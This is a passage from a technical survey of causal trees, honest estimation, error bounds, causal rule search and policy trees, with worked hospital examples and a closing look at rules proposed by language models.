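The split raises the average squared effect from 0.15² = 0.0225 to (0.30² + 0²)/2 = 0.0450. It also raises the penalty from 0.0047 to 0.0091, because there are two leaves to estimate instead of one. The score still rises from 0.0178 to 0.0359, so the algorithm makes the split.

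If the two estimates had been +18 and +12, the average squared effect would have risen by only 0.0009, less than the increase in the penalty. The break-even difference is about 13 points, or 1.4 standard errors. Athey and Imbens's algebra gives the same cutoff. A split that doesn't help predict outcomes improves the score when the squared t-statistic for the difference in effects exceeds 2. For a single question, noise alone produces a statistic that large about 16% of the time. An algorithm that tries hundreds of questions will therefore find useless ones that pass, which is why it needs cross-validation.

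A split can also improve the score when the treatment effect is the same on both sides, if it reduces noise by making outcomes within each leaf much more alike. Hadjipantelis, Chiang and Nagesh (2026), in *Significance-First Splitting*, consider this a flaw. They choose splits by the squared t-statistic alone and keep Athey and Imbens's score for pruning. Athey and Imbens had tested a similar rule against their own. It did as well as theirs in the simplest of three simulated designs, but its squared error was 24–38% higher in the most complex one, so splits that only reduce noise seem to help.

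The criterion assumes that treated and untreated patients within a leaf are comparable. In the hospital's original 200 records, where doctors chose whom to treat, the estimated effect is −20 points without a split and +10 within each severity group. Splitting on severity would reduce the average squared effect from 0.04 to 0.01, so the algorithm would keep everyone in one leaf and report that the drug does harm. For records like these, Athey and Imbens recommend weighting patients by their chance of treatment, which assumes no unmeasured confounding.

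### Honest estimation

The estimate of +30 points for patients under 65 is probably too high. The algorithm chose this question from many because the difference looked large, and noise tends to exaggerate the largest differences. Athey and Imbens call a tree honest if it uses one part of the data to choose the leaves and another to estimate the effects. To get an honest estimate, the hospital runs its other 400 patients through the finished tree. Suppose that among those under 65, 74 of 100 recover with the drug and 52 of 100 without it. The honest estimate is then +22 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 to 35.

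The second group of patients did not influence where the algorithm put the age cut. For them, "under 65" is like a group the researchers defined before the trial, so the textbook estimate is unbiased and its interval is valid. This holds no matter how many characteristics the algorithm searched or how it chose the leaves. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) uses the same argument for trees that a more complex model helps to build, since that model also uses only the first part of the data.

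Athey and Imbens checked the intervals in simulations with 2, 10 and 20 characteristics. Their honest trees' 90% intervals contained the true leaf effect 89–90% of the time, compared with 80–85% for trees that used the same data for both steps, which they call adaptive. Hadjipantelis and colleagues also report about 90% with a different splitting rule, as one would expect if honesty makes the intervals valid.

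The drawback is that each step uses only half the data. Athey and Imbens compared honest trees that used 500 observations for each step with adaptive trees that used all 1,000 for both. The honest trees' squared error was 8–32% higher, depending on the design.

The guarantee covers the average effect in a leaf, not the effect for each kind of patient in it. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old share the estimate of +22 points even if the drug helps one of them much more. The guarantee also applies to each interval separately. With ten leaves, an average of one of the ten 90% intervals will miss the true effect, and a hospital that acts on whichever leaf has the highest estimate is again favoring estimates that are high by chance.

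### Why greedy splitting produces tiny leaves

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2026), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, ask how well causal trees do when the estimate has to be accurate for every kind of patient. They choose a very easy case: a randomised trial in which the treatment has the same effect on everyone, the noise is well-behaved, and the characteristics are continuous and independent of each other. The right answer is a tree with no splits. They study three splitting rules, each with and without honesty. One rule picks the split that maximises

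$$\frac{n_L\, n_R}{n}\,\big(\hat\tau_L - \hat\tau_R\big)^2,$$

where $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of patients on the two sides and $n = n_L + n_R$. Apart from a constant factor, this is the gain in the first term of Athey and Imbens's score.

When the effect is constant, any difference between the two sides is noise. Small groups have noisier averages, but the factor $n_L n_R / n$ compensates for this, so a cut near the edge of the age range is about as likely to score highly as a cut in the middle. However, there are more separate chances of a high score near the edge. Moving a cut from the 500th-youngest patient to the 510th barely changes either average, so the two cuts score nearly the same. Moving it from the 5th to the 10th doubles the smaller group and can change that group's average substantially. Each doubling of the smaller group therefore adds roughly one separate chance of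 a high score. In a trial of 1,000 patients, there are about five doublings between 1 patient and 32, and four between 32 and 500. So about half the time, the best-scoring cut should leave no more than about 32 patients on one side.

This matches an earlier conjecture in *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Tian, 2022) that the logarithm of the smaller group's size is spread evenly over its possible range. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu prove a weaker result that is enough for their purpose. For any $b$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the first split leaves at most $n^b$ patients on one side is at least about $b/e$ in large trials, where $e \approx 2.718$. With $b = 1/2$, the chance is at least 18% that one side of the first split has no more than $\sqrt{n}$ patients, or 1,000 out of a million.

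The penalty in Athey and Imbens's score does little to prevent this, because it doesn't depend on leaf size. A leaf with ten patients adds as much to the penalty as a leaf with a thousand if outcomes vary equally in both.

### Worst-case error and average error

The first theorem of Cattaneo and colleagues concerns the worst error over all possible patients, written $\sup_x |\hat\tau(x) - \tau(x)|$. For any $b$ between 0 and 1, there are positive constants $C_1$ to $C_4$, which don't depend on the number of patients or the depth of the tree, such that

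$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} P\Big(\sup_x |\hat\tau(x)-\tau(x)| \ge C_1\, n^{-b/2}\sqrt{\log\log n}\Big) \ge C_2\, b \quad \text{(adaptive trees)},$$

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} P\Big(\sup_x |\hat\tau(x)-\tau(x)| \ge C_3\, n^{-b/2}\Big) \ge C_4\, b \quad \text{(honest trees)}.$$

The worst error can shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size, and the probability of this does not vanish as trials get larger. (For deep adaptive trees, two of the three splitting rules also need a limit on how fast depth grows with $n$.) With $b = 0.1$, going from a thousand patients to a million lowers the threshold $n^{-b/2}$ by only 29%, while the standard error for a group containing a fixed share of patients would fall by 97%. However, the guaranteed probability is proportional to $b$, so the slowest rates may occur only in a small fraction of trials.

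Honesty removes only the factor $\sqrt{\log\log n}$, which is about 1.7 for a billion patients, because it corrects bias and the problem here is variance. An honest estimate from four patients is unbiased but still has high variance.

Their second theorem concerns the mean squared effect error, which averages over patients. For trees of depth at most $K$, with $d$ recorded characteristics,

$$E\int |\hat\tau(x)-\tau(x)|^2\, dF(x) \;\le\; C\,\frac{2^K \log^4(n)\log(nd)}{n} \quad \text{(adaptive)}, \qquad C'\,\frac{2^K\log^5(n)}{n} \quad \text{(honest)},$$

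where $F$ is the distribution of patients' characteristics. So for a fixed depth, the average error shrinks almost as fast as $1/n$, in the same setting and for the same trees.

A short calculation for honest trees shows why both theorems can hold. If a leaf has $k$ patients, half of them treated, and outcomes have variance $\sigma^2$, then its effect estimate has variance $4\sigma^2/k$. About $k/n$ of the population falls in that leaf, so it adds $4\sigma^2/n$ to the mean squared error whatever $k$ is. The error in a very small leaf can therefore be large without adding more to the average, because the leaf applies to very few people. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, which accounts for the $2^K/n$ in the theorem.

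Any guarantee about the mean squared error of the effect estimates, including Kim and Bastani's, allows large errors for a small share of patients. Suppose the outcome is blood pressure and a tree's effect estimate is off by 5 mmHg for 1% of patients. This adds only 0.01 × 5² = 0.25 to the mean squared error, the same as an error of 0.5 mmHg for every patient. The difference between an error of 5 mmHg and one of 0.5 mmHg would matter a great deal to a doctor treating someone in that 1%.

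The worst-case results are more negative for deeper trees. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Tian study a version of the honest tree that uses fresh outcomes at every level. They prove that once its depth reaches about $\log\log n$, where $n$ is the number of patients, there is a non-vanishing probability that the worst error doesn't shrink at all as $n$ grows. For a billion patients, $\log\log n$ is about 3, an ordinary depth for a readable tree.

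*Consistency of Honest Decision Trees and Random Forests* (Bladt and Lemvig, 2026) proves that honest trees for predicting outcomes converge to the right answer under two main conditions. The leaf that a patient falls into must become narrow in every direction, and its volume times the number of patients must grow without limit. Convergence for all patients at once also requires that the smallest leaf not shrink too quickly. Greedy splitting can violate the conditions on leaf size, so these results don't contradict the lower bounds.

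### Evidence from simulations and a job-training trial

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu simulated trials with 1,000 people, two characteristics, a true effect of zero and noise with a standard deviation of 1. They repeated this 2,000 times for each of the six kinds of tree, at depths from 1 to 5. The error was smallest for people near the middle of both characteristics and grew towards the edges. At any given point, it also increased with depth. An estimate that ignored the characteristics and used all 1,000 people would have a standard error of about 0.06, compared with about 0.63 in a leaf with five treated and five untreated people.

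They also used data from the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, a randomised evaluation of training services in 16 areas of the United States. They kept each person's treatment and outcome but shuffled the characteristics within the treated group and within the untreated group. After shuffling, the characteristics can't predict the effect, so any variation that a tree finds is noise. The errors were again largest where there were few people, for all three splitting rules and with or without honesty, so the pattern doesn't depend on the smooth, evenly spread characteristics used in the simulations.

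### Minimum leaf sizes, balanced splits and forests

Athey and Imbens's simulations required at least 25 treated and 25 untreated observations in every leaf, which the theorems do not. With a standard deviation of 1, this minimum limits the standard error in any leaf to √(2/25), or about 0.28. That limit is the same for a trial of any size, so the worst error can vanish only if the minimum grows with the number of patients. Cattaneo and colleagues point out that users rarely set it this way. The default minimum in the causalTree software is only 2 treated and 2 untreated observations, for which the standard error is a full standard deviation.

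A large minimum leaf size prevents the tree from isolating any real group smaller than the minimum, and it can make bad splits more harmful. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example of a treatment that works only when one characteristic is below its midpoint. If the tree first makes a useless split on another characteristic, and that split cuts off only 5% of people, the next split can still find the real boundary using the other 95%. A large minimum may force the useless split closer to the middle, and the tree then has to find the boundary separately in each branch, with much less data.

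Another remedy is to require balanced splits, in which each side receives at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the patients in the parent leaf. Proofs that causal forests converge usually assume this. *Geodesic Causal Forests* (2026) still does, together with a minimum leaf size, and *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2026) requires a minimum number of patients per leaf. Balance makes small groups harder to isolate, because separating the fraction $\eta$ of patients with the highest or lowest values of a characteristic takes at least $\log(1/\eta)/\log(1/\alpha)$ splits, rounded up. With $\alpha = 0.2$, isolating the 1% of patients with the highest dose takes three splits instead of one, which makes the rule longer and adds chances to split on noise. The convergence guarantee also doesn't carry over to the unrestricted greedy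 trees that many people use.

Pruning helps less than one might expect. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Tian simulated a treatment effect that depends on the product of two characteristics, so neither predicts it alone. The tree's first split then essentially fits noise, even though the effect varies. Even after pruning, honest causal trees had large errors near the edges of the characteristics' ranges.

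A forest averages many trees. Each tree uses a random subsample of patients and, at each split, a random selection of characteristics, so the trees split in different places and a tiny leaf in one tree has little influence on the average. In a setting with a constant outcome and many characteristics, Cattaneo, Klusowski and Tian prove that a forest of honest one-split trees has nearly optimal error at *every* point. A forest has two more settings to tune than a single tree, the subsample size and the number of characteristics considered at each split. A forest of a hundred trees is also too complex to read, though causal distillation trees are designed to recover a readable model from one.

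### When honesty helps or hurts a forest

Popular software for causal forests uses honest estimation by default. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, tested this default on 7,500 datasets from a 2016 competition. Each dataset combines 58 real characteristics of 4,802 participants in an infant health programme with simulated outcomes, so the true effects are known. They reassigned treatment at random, trained forests with and without honest estimation on 4,000 participants, and tested them on the remaining 802. They excluded 496 datasets in which neither kind of forest detected any variation in effects.

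On the other 7,004, adaptive forests were more accurate 75% of the time. The result depended on how much the effects varied relative to the noise. In the 10% of datasets with the weakest signal, honest forests needed about 7% less data to match adaptive ones, but with stronger signals they needed up to 27% more.

Hou and Fernández-Loría explain this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose a treatment helps people with some trait by 10 points and harms everyone else by 10, and a tree makes only one split. If an honest tree splits on the right trait 70% of the time and otherwise estimates an effect of zero on average, its average estimate for people with the trait is 7 points. An adaptive tree uses twice as much data to choose the split. If it splits on the right trait 85% of the time and then overestimates the effect at 11 points, its average estimate is about 9.4, which is closer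 to the truth. They prove that in this simple setting the adaptive tree's bias is never larger than the honest tree's. Honest forests have lower variance, however, which matters most when the signal is weak.

Adaptive forests also lost more accuracy when they were the worse choice. On average, they then captured 5.4 percentage points less of the true variation in effects than honest forests did, whereas honest forests captured 4.6 points less when they were the worse choice. A rule that used the honest forest unless cross-validation clearly favoured the adaptive one had the smallest average loss, at 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 for always choosing adaptive and 3.4 for always choosing honest.

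This measure of accuracy is an average over people, so large errors in a small group would barely change it. It also doesn't assess confidence intervals, for which Hou and Fernández-Loría still recommend honesty. They suggest that an analyst who needs both accurate estimates and confidence intervals could fit an honest forest for intervals and tests, and a separate adaptive one for deciding whom to treat.

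## Searching for the rule or treatment policy with the best proven effect

A causal tree assigns every patient to a group. A hospital may want something narrower, such as the single condition that improves recovery most or a short policy for deciding whom to treat. An algorithm can score thousands of candidates and return the one with the highest score. That score is too high on average, because candidates whose scores are inflated by chance are more likely to be selected.

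### Why a rule that covers four people can win

Suppose the hospital has 800 records, 480 of them from patients who recovered, and an algorithm compares the patients who satisfy a rule with those who don't.

| | Recovered, rule holds | Recovered, rule doesn't hold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 4 of 4 (100%) | 476 of 796 (60%) | +40 points |
| Rule B | 280 of 400 (70%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | +20 points |

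If rule A's condition had nothing to do with recovery, its four patients would still all recover 13% of the time. An algorithm that tests 1,000 useless rules covering four patients each will find about 130 that look as good as A. The gap for rule B is almost six standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred million tries. But an algorithm that ranks rules by the raw difference puts A above B. Rules that hold for almost everyone cause the same problem, since they leave only a few patients to compare with.

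### A cautious score for causal rules

Budhathoki and colleagues start from the adjusted effect of a rule, which is causal if the input is admissible. It is the average difference between outcomes with and without the rule inside each stratum, meaning a group of patients with the same values of the control variables. The obvious estimate uses the observed recovery rates as they are. To keep tiny groups from winning, the authors subtract an allowance for noise. Suppose that in stratum $z$ the rule $\sigma$ holds for $n_\sigma$ patients, of whom $a$ recovered, and fails for $n_{\bar\sigma}$ patients, of whom $c$ recovered. The score for the stratum is

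$$\tau(z) = \frac{a+1}{n_\sigma+2} - \frac{c+1}{n_{\bar\sigma}+2} - \frac{\beta}{2\sqrt{n_\sigma+2}} - \frac{\beta}{2\sqrt{n_{\bar\sigma}+2}},$$

and the score for the rule is the average of $\tau(z)$, weighted by the size of each stratum. The added ones and twos keep the formula defined when a rule covers nobody or everybody in a stratum. A recovery rate from $n$ patients has a standard error of at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, so each subtracted term is $\beta$ times the largest standard error the rate could have. The authors set $\beta = 2$ in most experiments.

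With all 800 patients in one stratum, rule B now scores higher than rule A. Rule A scores 0.83 − 0.60 − 0.41 − 0.04, which is about −0.21 when computed from the unrounded terms, and rule B scores 0.70 − 0.50 − 0.05 − 0.05 = +0.10.

The subtracted terms shrink to zero as the groups on both sides of the rule grow in every stratum, so the score of any given rule converges to its true effect, a property statisticians call consistency. In a finite sample, the score of a rule chosen in advance will exceed the true effect at most about 2% of the time. This limit doesn't hold for the highest-scoring of thousands of rules, and Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that they don't control the chance that at least one score is too high. They argue that correcting for this directly would make the search ineffective. The score is a good way to rank rules, but a hospital that wants to know the effect of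 the top rule should estimate it again on fresh records, as with honest trees.

Adding control variables lowers a rule's score. The method adds up the allowances from all strata as if every error went in the same direction, although errors in different strata partly cancel. If the 800 patients fall into four equal strata and rule B has the same 20-point difference in each, its score drops from 0.10 to about zero, and with sixteen strata it drops to about −0.20. Controlling for more confounders makes the causal claim more credible, but the hospital then needs much more data before any rule scores above zero.

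### Finding the best rule without scoring them all

Fifty possible conditions give about $10^{15}$ combinations, too many to score one by one. Budhathoki and colleagues use branch and bound. The algorithm starts with the empty rule and adds conditions in a fixed order, so it reaches each rule only once. At every rule it calculates an optimistic bound, a score that none of the rule's longer versions can beat. If the bound is below the best score so far, the algorithm discards all those longer versions at once.

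The bound relies on the fact that adding a condition can only remove patients from a rule. In the best imaginable case, the new conditions remove every covered patient who did not recover and keep some number $k$ of those who did. With $n$ patients and $n_1$ recoveries in the stratum, the bound is

$$\max_{0 \le k \le a}\;\left[\frac{k+1}{k+2} - \frac{n_1-k+1}{n-k+2} - \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k+2}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-k+2}}\right)\right].$$

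For rule B this is 0.51, so longer versions of B are worth exploring. For rule A it is −0.21, which is below B's score of 0.10, so once the algorithm has found B, it can drop A and every rule that extends A.

The published formula fails for strata in which the rule covers no patients who recovered. Suppose a stratum has 1,000 patients and 100 recoveries, and a rule covers 100 patients, none of whom recovered. The formula gives an upper bound of −0.34, but the rule itself scores −0.23, because the allowance for noise is smaller for 100 patients than for none. With several strata, an error like this could make the algorithm discard the best rule. A strict proof of optimality has to treat these strata separately.

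Users can also accept an approximate answer. With a factor $\gamma = 0.8$, the algorithm prunes more and returns a rule that scores at least 80% of the maximum. The experiments used 22 standard datasets, each with one attribute as the control. The search was exact on 18 of them, taking seconds on most and 14 minutes on the slowest. On a dataset of 67,557 board-game positions with 61 variables, the search finished within an hour only when $\gamma$ was lowered to 0.3.

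### What the tests of reliable rules show

In simulations, one variable affected the outcome, one confounder influenced both, and five other variables were irrelevant. The simulations used 100 samples at each size from 100 to 3,000 records. At every size, the rule with the best cautious score had a true effect closer to the maximum than the rule with the best raw score, even though both scores adjusted for the confounder. In another test, the cautious score identified the one relevant condition more often than two rival scores did, and its success rate quickly approached 100% as samples grew. Neither rival adjusted for the confounder, so the cautious score's advantage in this test may come from its caution, its adjustment, or both.

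On the Titanic passenger records, the highest-scoring rule was "female and travelling in first or second class", which covers 19% of passengers and scores 0.576. About half the women in third class died, compared with a tenth of those in first and second. The second and third rules add a limit on family size to the same rule and score 0.573 and 0.572, so the top three amount to one finding. The analysis used no controls, based on a judgement that no variable confounded survival. The 0.576 is therefore the plain difference in survival rates minus the allowance for noise, and it can be read as causal only if that judgement is correct.

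### Lists that rank groups by effect

A hospital that doesn't have enough of a drug for everyone may want to know whom to treat first. In *Causal Falling Rule Lists*, Wang and Rudin (2015) learn a rule list in which each line gives a treatment effect and the effects decrease from top to bottom, so the list is also an order of priority.

The algorithm first collects every short combination of conditions that holds for enough people. For each candidate list, it fits a separate regression in each group, adjusting for the recorded characteristics and assuming that the effect is the same for everyone in the group. It then scores the list by how well the data support it, averaging over the possible values of the list's parameters, which penalises needless complexity. The search uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the list, keeps those that improve the score, and sometimes keeps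 one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. The search does not certify that the final list is the best one, and the paper proves nothing about the error of the estimated effects.

Their main example uses the hourly wages of 7,548 Americans in 1995, with being male as the "treatment". The top group is white people in professional jobs, with an effect of \$5.49 an hour, and the effects fall to \$0.55 in the last of seven groups. They also estimated each effect by matching similar men and women, a method that doesn't force the effects to fall from one group to the next. More than half the sample is in the fifth group, people without college education who don't work for the government. Its effect is \$1.86 in the list but \$2.73 by matching, which would put it second.

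The model assumes that effects decrease down the list, so the data can't contradict that order. Wang and Rudin acknowledge that the constraint inflates estimates relative to matching. In their simulations, the lists came closer to the truth as samples grew, but the simulated effects were designed to decrease down the list. A hospital should therefore estimate each group's effect without the constraint before treating patients in the listed order.

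### Rule sets for a group that benefits more

*Causal Rule Sets for Identifying Subgroups with Enhanced Treatment Effect* (Wang and Rudin, 2017) looks for one group of people with a larger treatment effect than average. (This is Tong Wang; Fulton Wang co-wrote the paper on lists.) A person belongs to the group if at least one of a few short rules applies. Using several rules allows the group to have an irregular shape, because a single rule can only describe a box, such as an age range combined with an income range.

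The algorithm trains one random forest on treated people and another on untreated people, and uses the difference between their predictions as a rough estimate of each person's treatment effect. It collects conditions common among people with positive estimates, then searches for the set that best fits the data under a logistic regression that lets the treatment effect differ for people the set covers. A prior distribution favours sets with few, short rules.

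The paper proves two theorems about the search. The first gives an upper bound on how well any rule set can fit the data. This bound is the fit of an ideal set that covers exactly the treated people with good outcomes and the untreated people with bad ones, which real rules can rarely achieve. The second theorem limits the number of rules in the best model, and the limit tightens as the search finds better models. Neither theorem bounds the error in the group's estimated treatment effect. The search is again a form of simulated annealing, stopped after 150 steps in the paper's simulations.

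In those simulations, five randomly chosen rules defined the true group, and the algorithm usually recovered it within 100 steps. Errors rose slightly when the number of candidate rules grew from 5,000 to 25,000. In a survey about coupons for drivers, the algorithm found a group for whom a shop in the direction they are already driving raises coupon acceptance by 40 percentage points. The rules for this group mostly describe snowy weather and cover 8.9% of the test cases.

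To control confounding, the method is meant to select rules under which treated and untreated people are alike, which it tests by comparing their averages. The paper keeps rules with $p < 0.05$, but a small $p$-value is evidence that the groups *differ*, so anyone who follows the instruction as printed would keep the wrong rules.

A larger group usually has a smaller effect, and the data don't determine the right balance between size and effect. Chiu therefore produces a range of rule sets, none better than another on every criterion, and lets the user choose. He splits the sample to get valid estimates for the chosen group.

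### Ensembles that add up effects

Lee, Bargagli-Stoffi and Dominici (2020), in *Causal Rule Ensemble*, let rules overlap and add their effects together. The output is a baseline effect plus a correction for each rule that applies:

$$\tau(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 r_1(x) + \dots + \beta_M r_M(x),$$

where $r_j(x)$ is 1 if rule $j$ applies to a person with characteristics $x$ and 0 otherwise.

The method first splits the sample into two parts. On the discovery part, it estimates each person's effect with any suitable estimator, fits many trees to those estimates, and takes every node of every tree as a candidate rule. A regression that penalises extra terms then keeps the few rules that matter most. On the second part, the method estimates each person's effect afresh and fits the coefficients $\beta_j$ by ordinary regression.

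The paper proves that the coefficients converge to the right values and that their confidence intervals are valid in large samples. The proof assumes that the individual estimates have no systematic error and that effects add up in this way. It also takes the rules as given, so the paper uses simulations to test whether the discovery step finds the right ones. The ensemble found more of the true rules than honest causal trees did, especially when there were four true rules instead of two, and it returned 4 to 7 rules where the trees returned 10 to 84. With 2,000 people, its effect estimates were about as accurate as those of the black-box method it summarises (an error of 0.231 against 0.237). With 500 people, they were 22% less accurate.

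They then studied air pollution and deaths among 110,911 matched pairs of older Americans. In the baseline group, mostly white people over 85, high exposure to fine particles raised five-year mortality by 7.0 percentage points. The rules subtract 2.7 points for people aged 80 or under, and 3.3 points for people aged 85 or under whose income is too high for Medicaid, the public insurance for poorer Americans. For a white man of 70 who doesn't qualify for Medicaid, the corrected effect is −0.2 points.

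These differences between groups are fragile. The marginal sensitivity model limits how far a hidden factor can shift the odds of exposure. With the limit set at 1.04, a shift of only 4%, none of the differences remains statistically significant, though the effect in the baseline group does. In the hormone therapy data of Kallus and Zhou, ordinary recorded variables shifted the odds by up to about 20%. The claim that pollution harms the baseline group is therefore much better supported than the claim about who is less vulnerable.

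### Policy trees and the gap to the best tree

A hospital that only needs to decide whom to treat can skip estimating the treatment's effect on every group. In *Efficient Policy Learning*, Athey and Wager (2017) search directly for the policy with the best average outcome within a permitted class, such as two-level decision trees. Each leaf of such a tree contains a decision, "treat" or "don't treat".

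They begin by giving each patient a doubly robust score, which combines a model of outcomes with a model of who gets treated:

$$\text{score} = \hat\mu_1(x) - \hat\mu_0(x) + \begin{cases} \dfrac{y - \hat\mu_1(x)}{\hat e(x)} & \text{for a treated patient,} \\[2ex] -\dfrac{y - \hat\mu_0(x)}{1 - \hat e(x)} & \text{for an untreated patient.} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ stands for the patient's characteristics and $y$ for the outcome. $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, and $\hat e$ is the predicted chance of treatment. The last term corrects the outcome model using its error on the patient's actual outcome. To avoid overfitting, the predictions for each patient come from models trained on other patients.

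In the original 200-patient example, severe cases have an 80% chance of treatment and recover at rates of 40% with the drug and 30% without. A treated patient who recovered gets a score of 0.10 + 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.85, and an untreated patient who recovered gets 0.10 − 5 × 0.7 = −3.40. A single score is not a useful estimate of one person's effect, but the scores of all 100 severe cases average 0.10, the correct effect. If the outcome model is wrong and predicts 35% with or without the drug, it implies an effect of zero. The correction then averages 0.0625 for the 80 treated patients and 0.25 for the 20 untreated ones, so the overall average is still 0.10. If the outcome model is right but the chance of treatment is wrong, the outcome model's errors average zero and the result is again 0.10. Statisticians call the score doubly robust because it needs only one of the two models to be right. It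 does not protect against a hidden confounder, which would bias both.

The best decision in a leaf is to treat if its scores, each reduced by the cost of treatment, add up to more than zero. With 28 characteristics and ten possible cuts for each, an exact search for the best tree must consider 280 possible questions at each split. For each first question, an algorithm can find the best second question separately on each side, which takes 280 × 560, or about 157,000, evaluations. A third level raises this to about 88 million, so exact search suits shallow trees.

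Athey and Wager measure success by regret, the difference in average outcome between the best policy in the class and the learned one. For large enough samples they prove that

$$E[\text{regret}] \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d\; S^*}{n}\Big(1 + \big\lfloor \log_4 (S/S^*) \big\rfloor\Big)}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $S^*$ is the variance in evaluating the best policy, $S$ is the average squared score, and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, which measures how flexibly its policies can divide up patients. The factor with the logarithm is usually 1. Quadrupling the number of patients halves the bound, and each extra level of a tree roughly doubles $d$, which raises the bound by about 40%. The proof requires overlap and either no unmeasured confounding or a suitable instrument. The two prediction models may converge fairly slowly, since it is enough for the mean squared error of each to shrink faster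 than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Kitagawa and Tetenov had already reached the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate when the chances of treatment are known, as in a trial. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes the main advance of Athey and Wager as extending such guarantees to records where those chances are unknown. Athey and Wager also prove that, in general, no method can improve on how their guarantee depends on $d$ and $n$.

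The bound is compatible with the poor worst-case accuracy of causal trees because regret is an average over patients. A wrong decision adds little regret when the true effect is close to the cost of treatment or when the leaf contains few patients. The bound cannot be calculated for a particular hospital, since neither $C$ nor the required sample size is known. Regret is measured only against trees of the same depth, so a policy with zero regret can still be much worse than a deeper tree, or hardly better than treating nobody.

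The theorem covers only trees that solve the optimisation exactly, as Athey and Wager warn. For their examples they used evtree, a software package whose evolutionary search doesn't certify that it has found the optimum.

They tested the method on a Californian programme of training and job-search help for 19,170 people on welfare. Four counties had each run a randomised trial with a different chance of treatment, so pooling their data without recording the county creates confounding. A raw comparison gave an effect on income of \$208 a quarter. Adjusting for the recorded characteristics gave \$141, close to the \$146 they got using the true chances of treatment, so the adjustment worked in this case.

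With the cost set at \$140 per quarter, a two-level tree improved on random assignment by \$81, a causal forest by \$80, a two-level tree fitted with Kitagawa and Tetenov's scores by \$55, and a one-level tree by \$50. The standard errors are about \$28, so the order of the methods is uncertain, but there is no sign that the readable tree does worse than the forest. The analysis used race and gender to adjust for confounding but kept them out of the tree, since an agency can't legally allocate help on that basis.

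### Best on the data, reliably estimated, and causal

Even when a search finds the best rule and estimates its effect reliably, the rule can be wrong about what an action would do. Suppose the original hospital collects 20,000 records in the same proportions as its first 200, but leaves out severity. The rule "no drug" then scores 0.70 − 0.50 − 0.02 = +0.18. If the drug is the only variable allowed in rules, an exact search will certify "no drug" as the best rule, and another 20,000 records from the same hospital will confirm the 20-point difference. But withholding the drug lowers recovery by 10 points. Once the analyst controls for severity, "drug" scores highest, at about +0.07.

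Each method needs a separate answer to each of the three questions:

| Method | Is the result the best candidate? | What supports the estimate? | What makes it causal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable causal rules | Exact search, or within a stated factor, apart from the flaw in the bound | Consistency for a given rule, but no bound for the winner | Admissible input |
| Causal falling rule lists | No certificate | Simulations only | No unmeasured confounding |
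| Causal rule sets | No certificate | Simulations and held-out data | No unmeasured confounding |
| Causal rule ensemble | No certificate | Large-sample theory for given rules | No unmeasured confounding, overlap |
| Policy trees | Only with exact search | A bound on regret, not on each leaf's effect | No unmeasured confounding or an instrument, overlap |

More computing can settle which candidate is best, and more data usually improve the estimate. But only a trial or knowledge of how people came to be treated can support the causal claim in the last column.

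### Rules proposed by language models

Language models can propose rules without a list of candidate conditions, which makes the scope of the later checks especially important. *Causality by Abstraction* (Biswas, Pedrielli and Candan, 2026) presents ruleXplain, a system that describes how a simulator's inputs affect its output over time. One simulator in the paper models an epidemic, with testing rates as inputs and daily infections as the output. A typical rule has the form "if one input rises slowly while another stays low, the output will peak some days later".

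An optimiser first finds 20 different input series that produce nearly the same output. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads a few representative ones, without being told what the variables stand for, and writes a set of rules. It then writes a new input series that follows the rules, and the simulator calculates the output. If the output is too far from the target, GPT-4.1 revises the rules and tries again. Some of the hints for these revisions are still written by hand.

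The rules carry information. The model's inputs reproduced the target much better when it had the rules than when it had neither rules nor examples. Reversing some of the rules made its inputs clearly worse at matching new targets. However, the timing of the main phases was right even without rules, probably because fixed parameters of the simulator determine it.

The system sets the simulator's inputs itself, so hidden confounding isn't a problem inside the simulation. But each round tests only one input series that satisfies the rules. Confirming an if-then rule would require trying many series that satisfy its condition, including unusual ones, and looking for failures. Biswas and colleagues don't aim to recover the simulator's true rules. None of these tests can show that the simulator is right about real epidemics.

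*Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani, Adriano and Giese, 2026) starts from legal and safety principles instead of data. Its system uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to break a driving goal into causes, merge duplicates, translate the causes into logic, and decide which ones are necessary or sufficient for the goal. The design then calls for checking whether each rule is well formed, whether it contradicts existing rules, and whether it preserves required safety properties. The paper reports results only for proposing and translating rules, and leaves automated conflict detection to future work.

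In one scenario, a car has to merge into heavy traffic. The model listed four causes and labelled only two as necessary: an attentive driver in control, and a safe and legal speed. Later it listed each of the four as a necessary set by itself, including enough distance from other vehicles. A set with one member is necessary only if that member is, so these labels contradict each other. In another scenario, the goal is to keep a constant speed on a motorway. One set of conditions that the model labelled sufficient doesn't rule out an obstacle on the road.

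Logical checks could catch the contradiction, but they can't establish that a rule is true. According to one translated rule, if traffic isn't dense, the car has safe distances in front and behind. The rule is well formed and may be consistent with the rest of the system, but it is false whenever a car is tailgating on an otherwise empty road. Rehan and colleagues write that they don't intend to verify causality statistically. They also used ChatGPT to extend the list of legal and safety principles, so some of the premises the rules must agree with come from a language model too.

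## Turning a black-box effect model into a readable one

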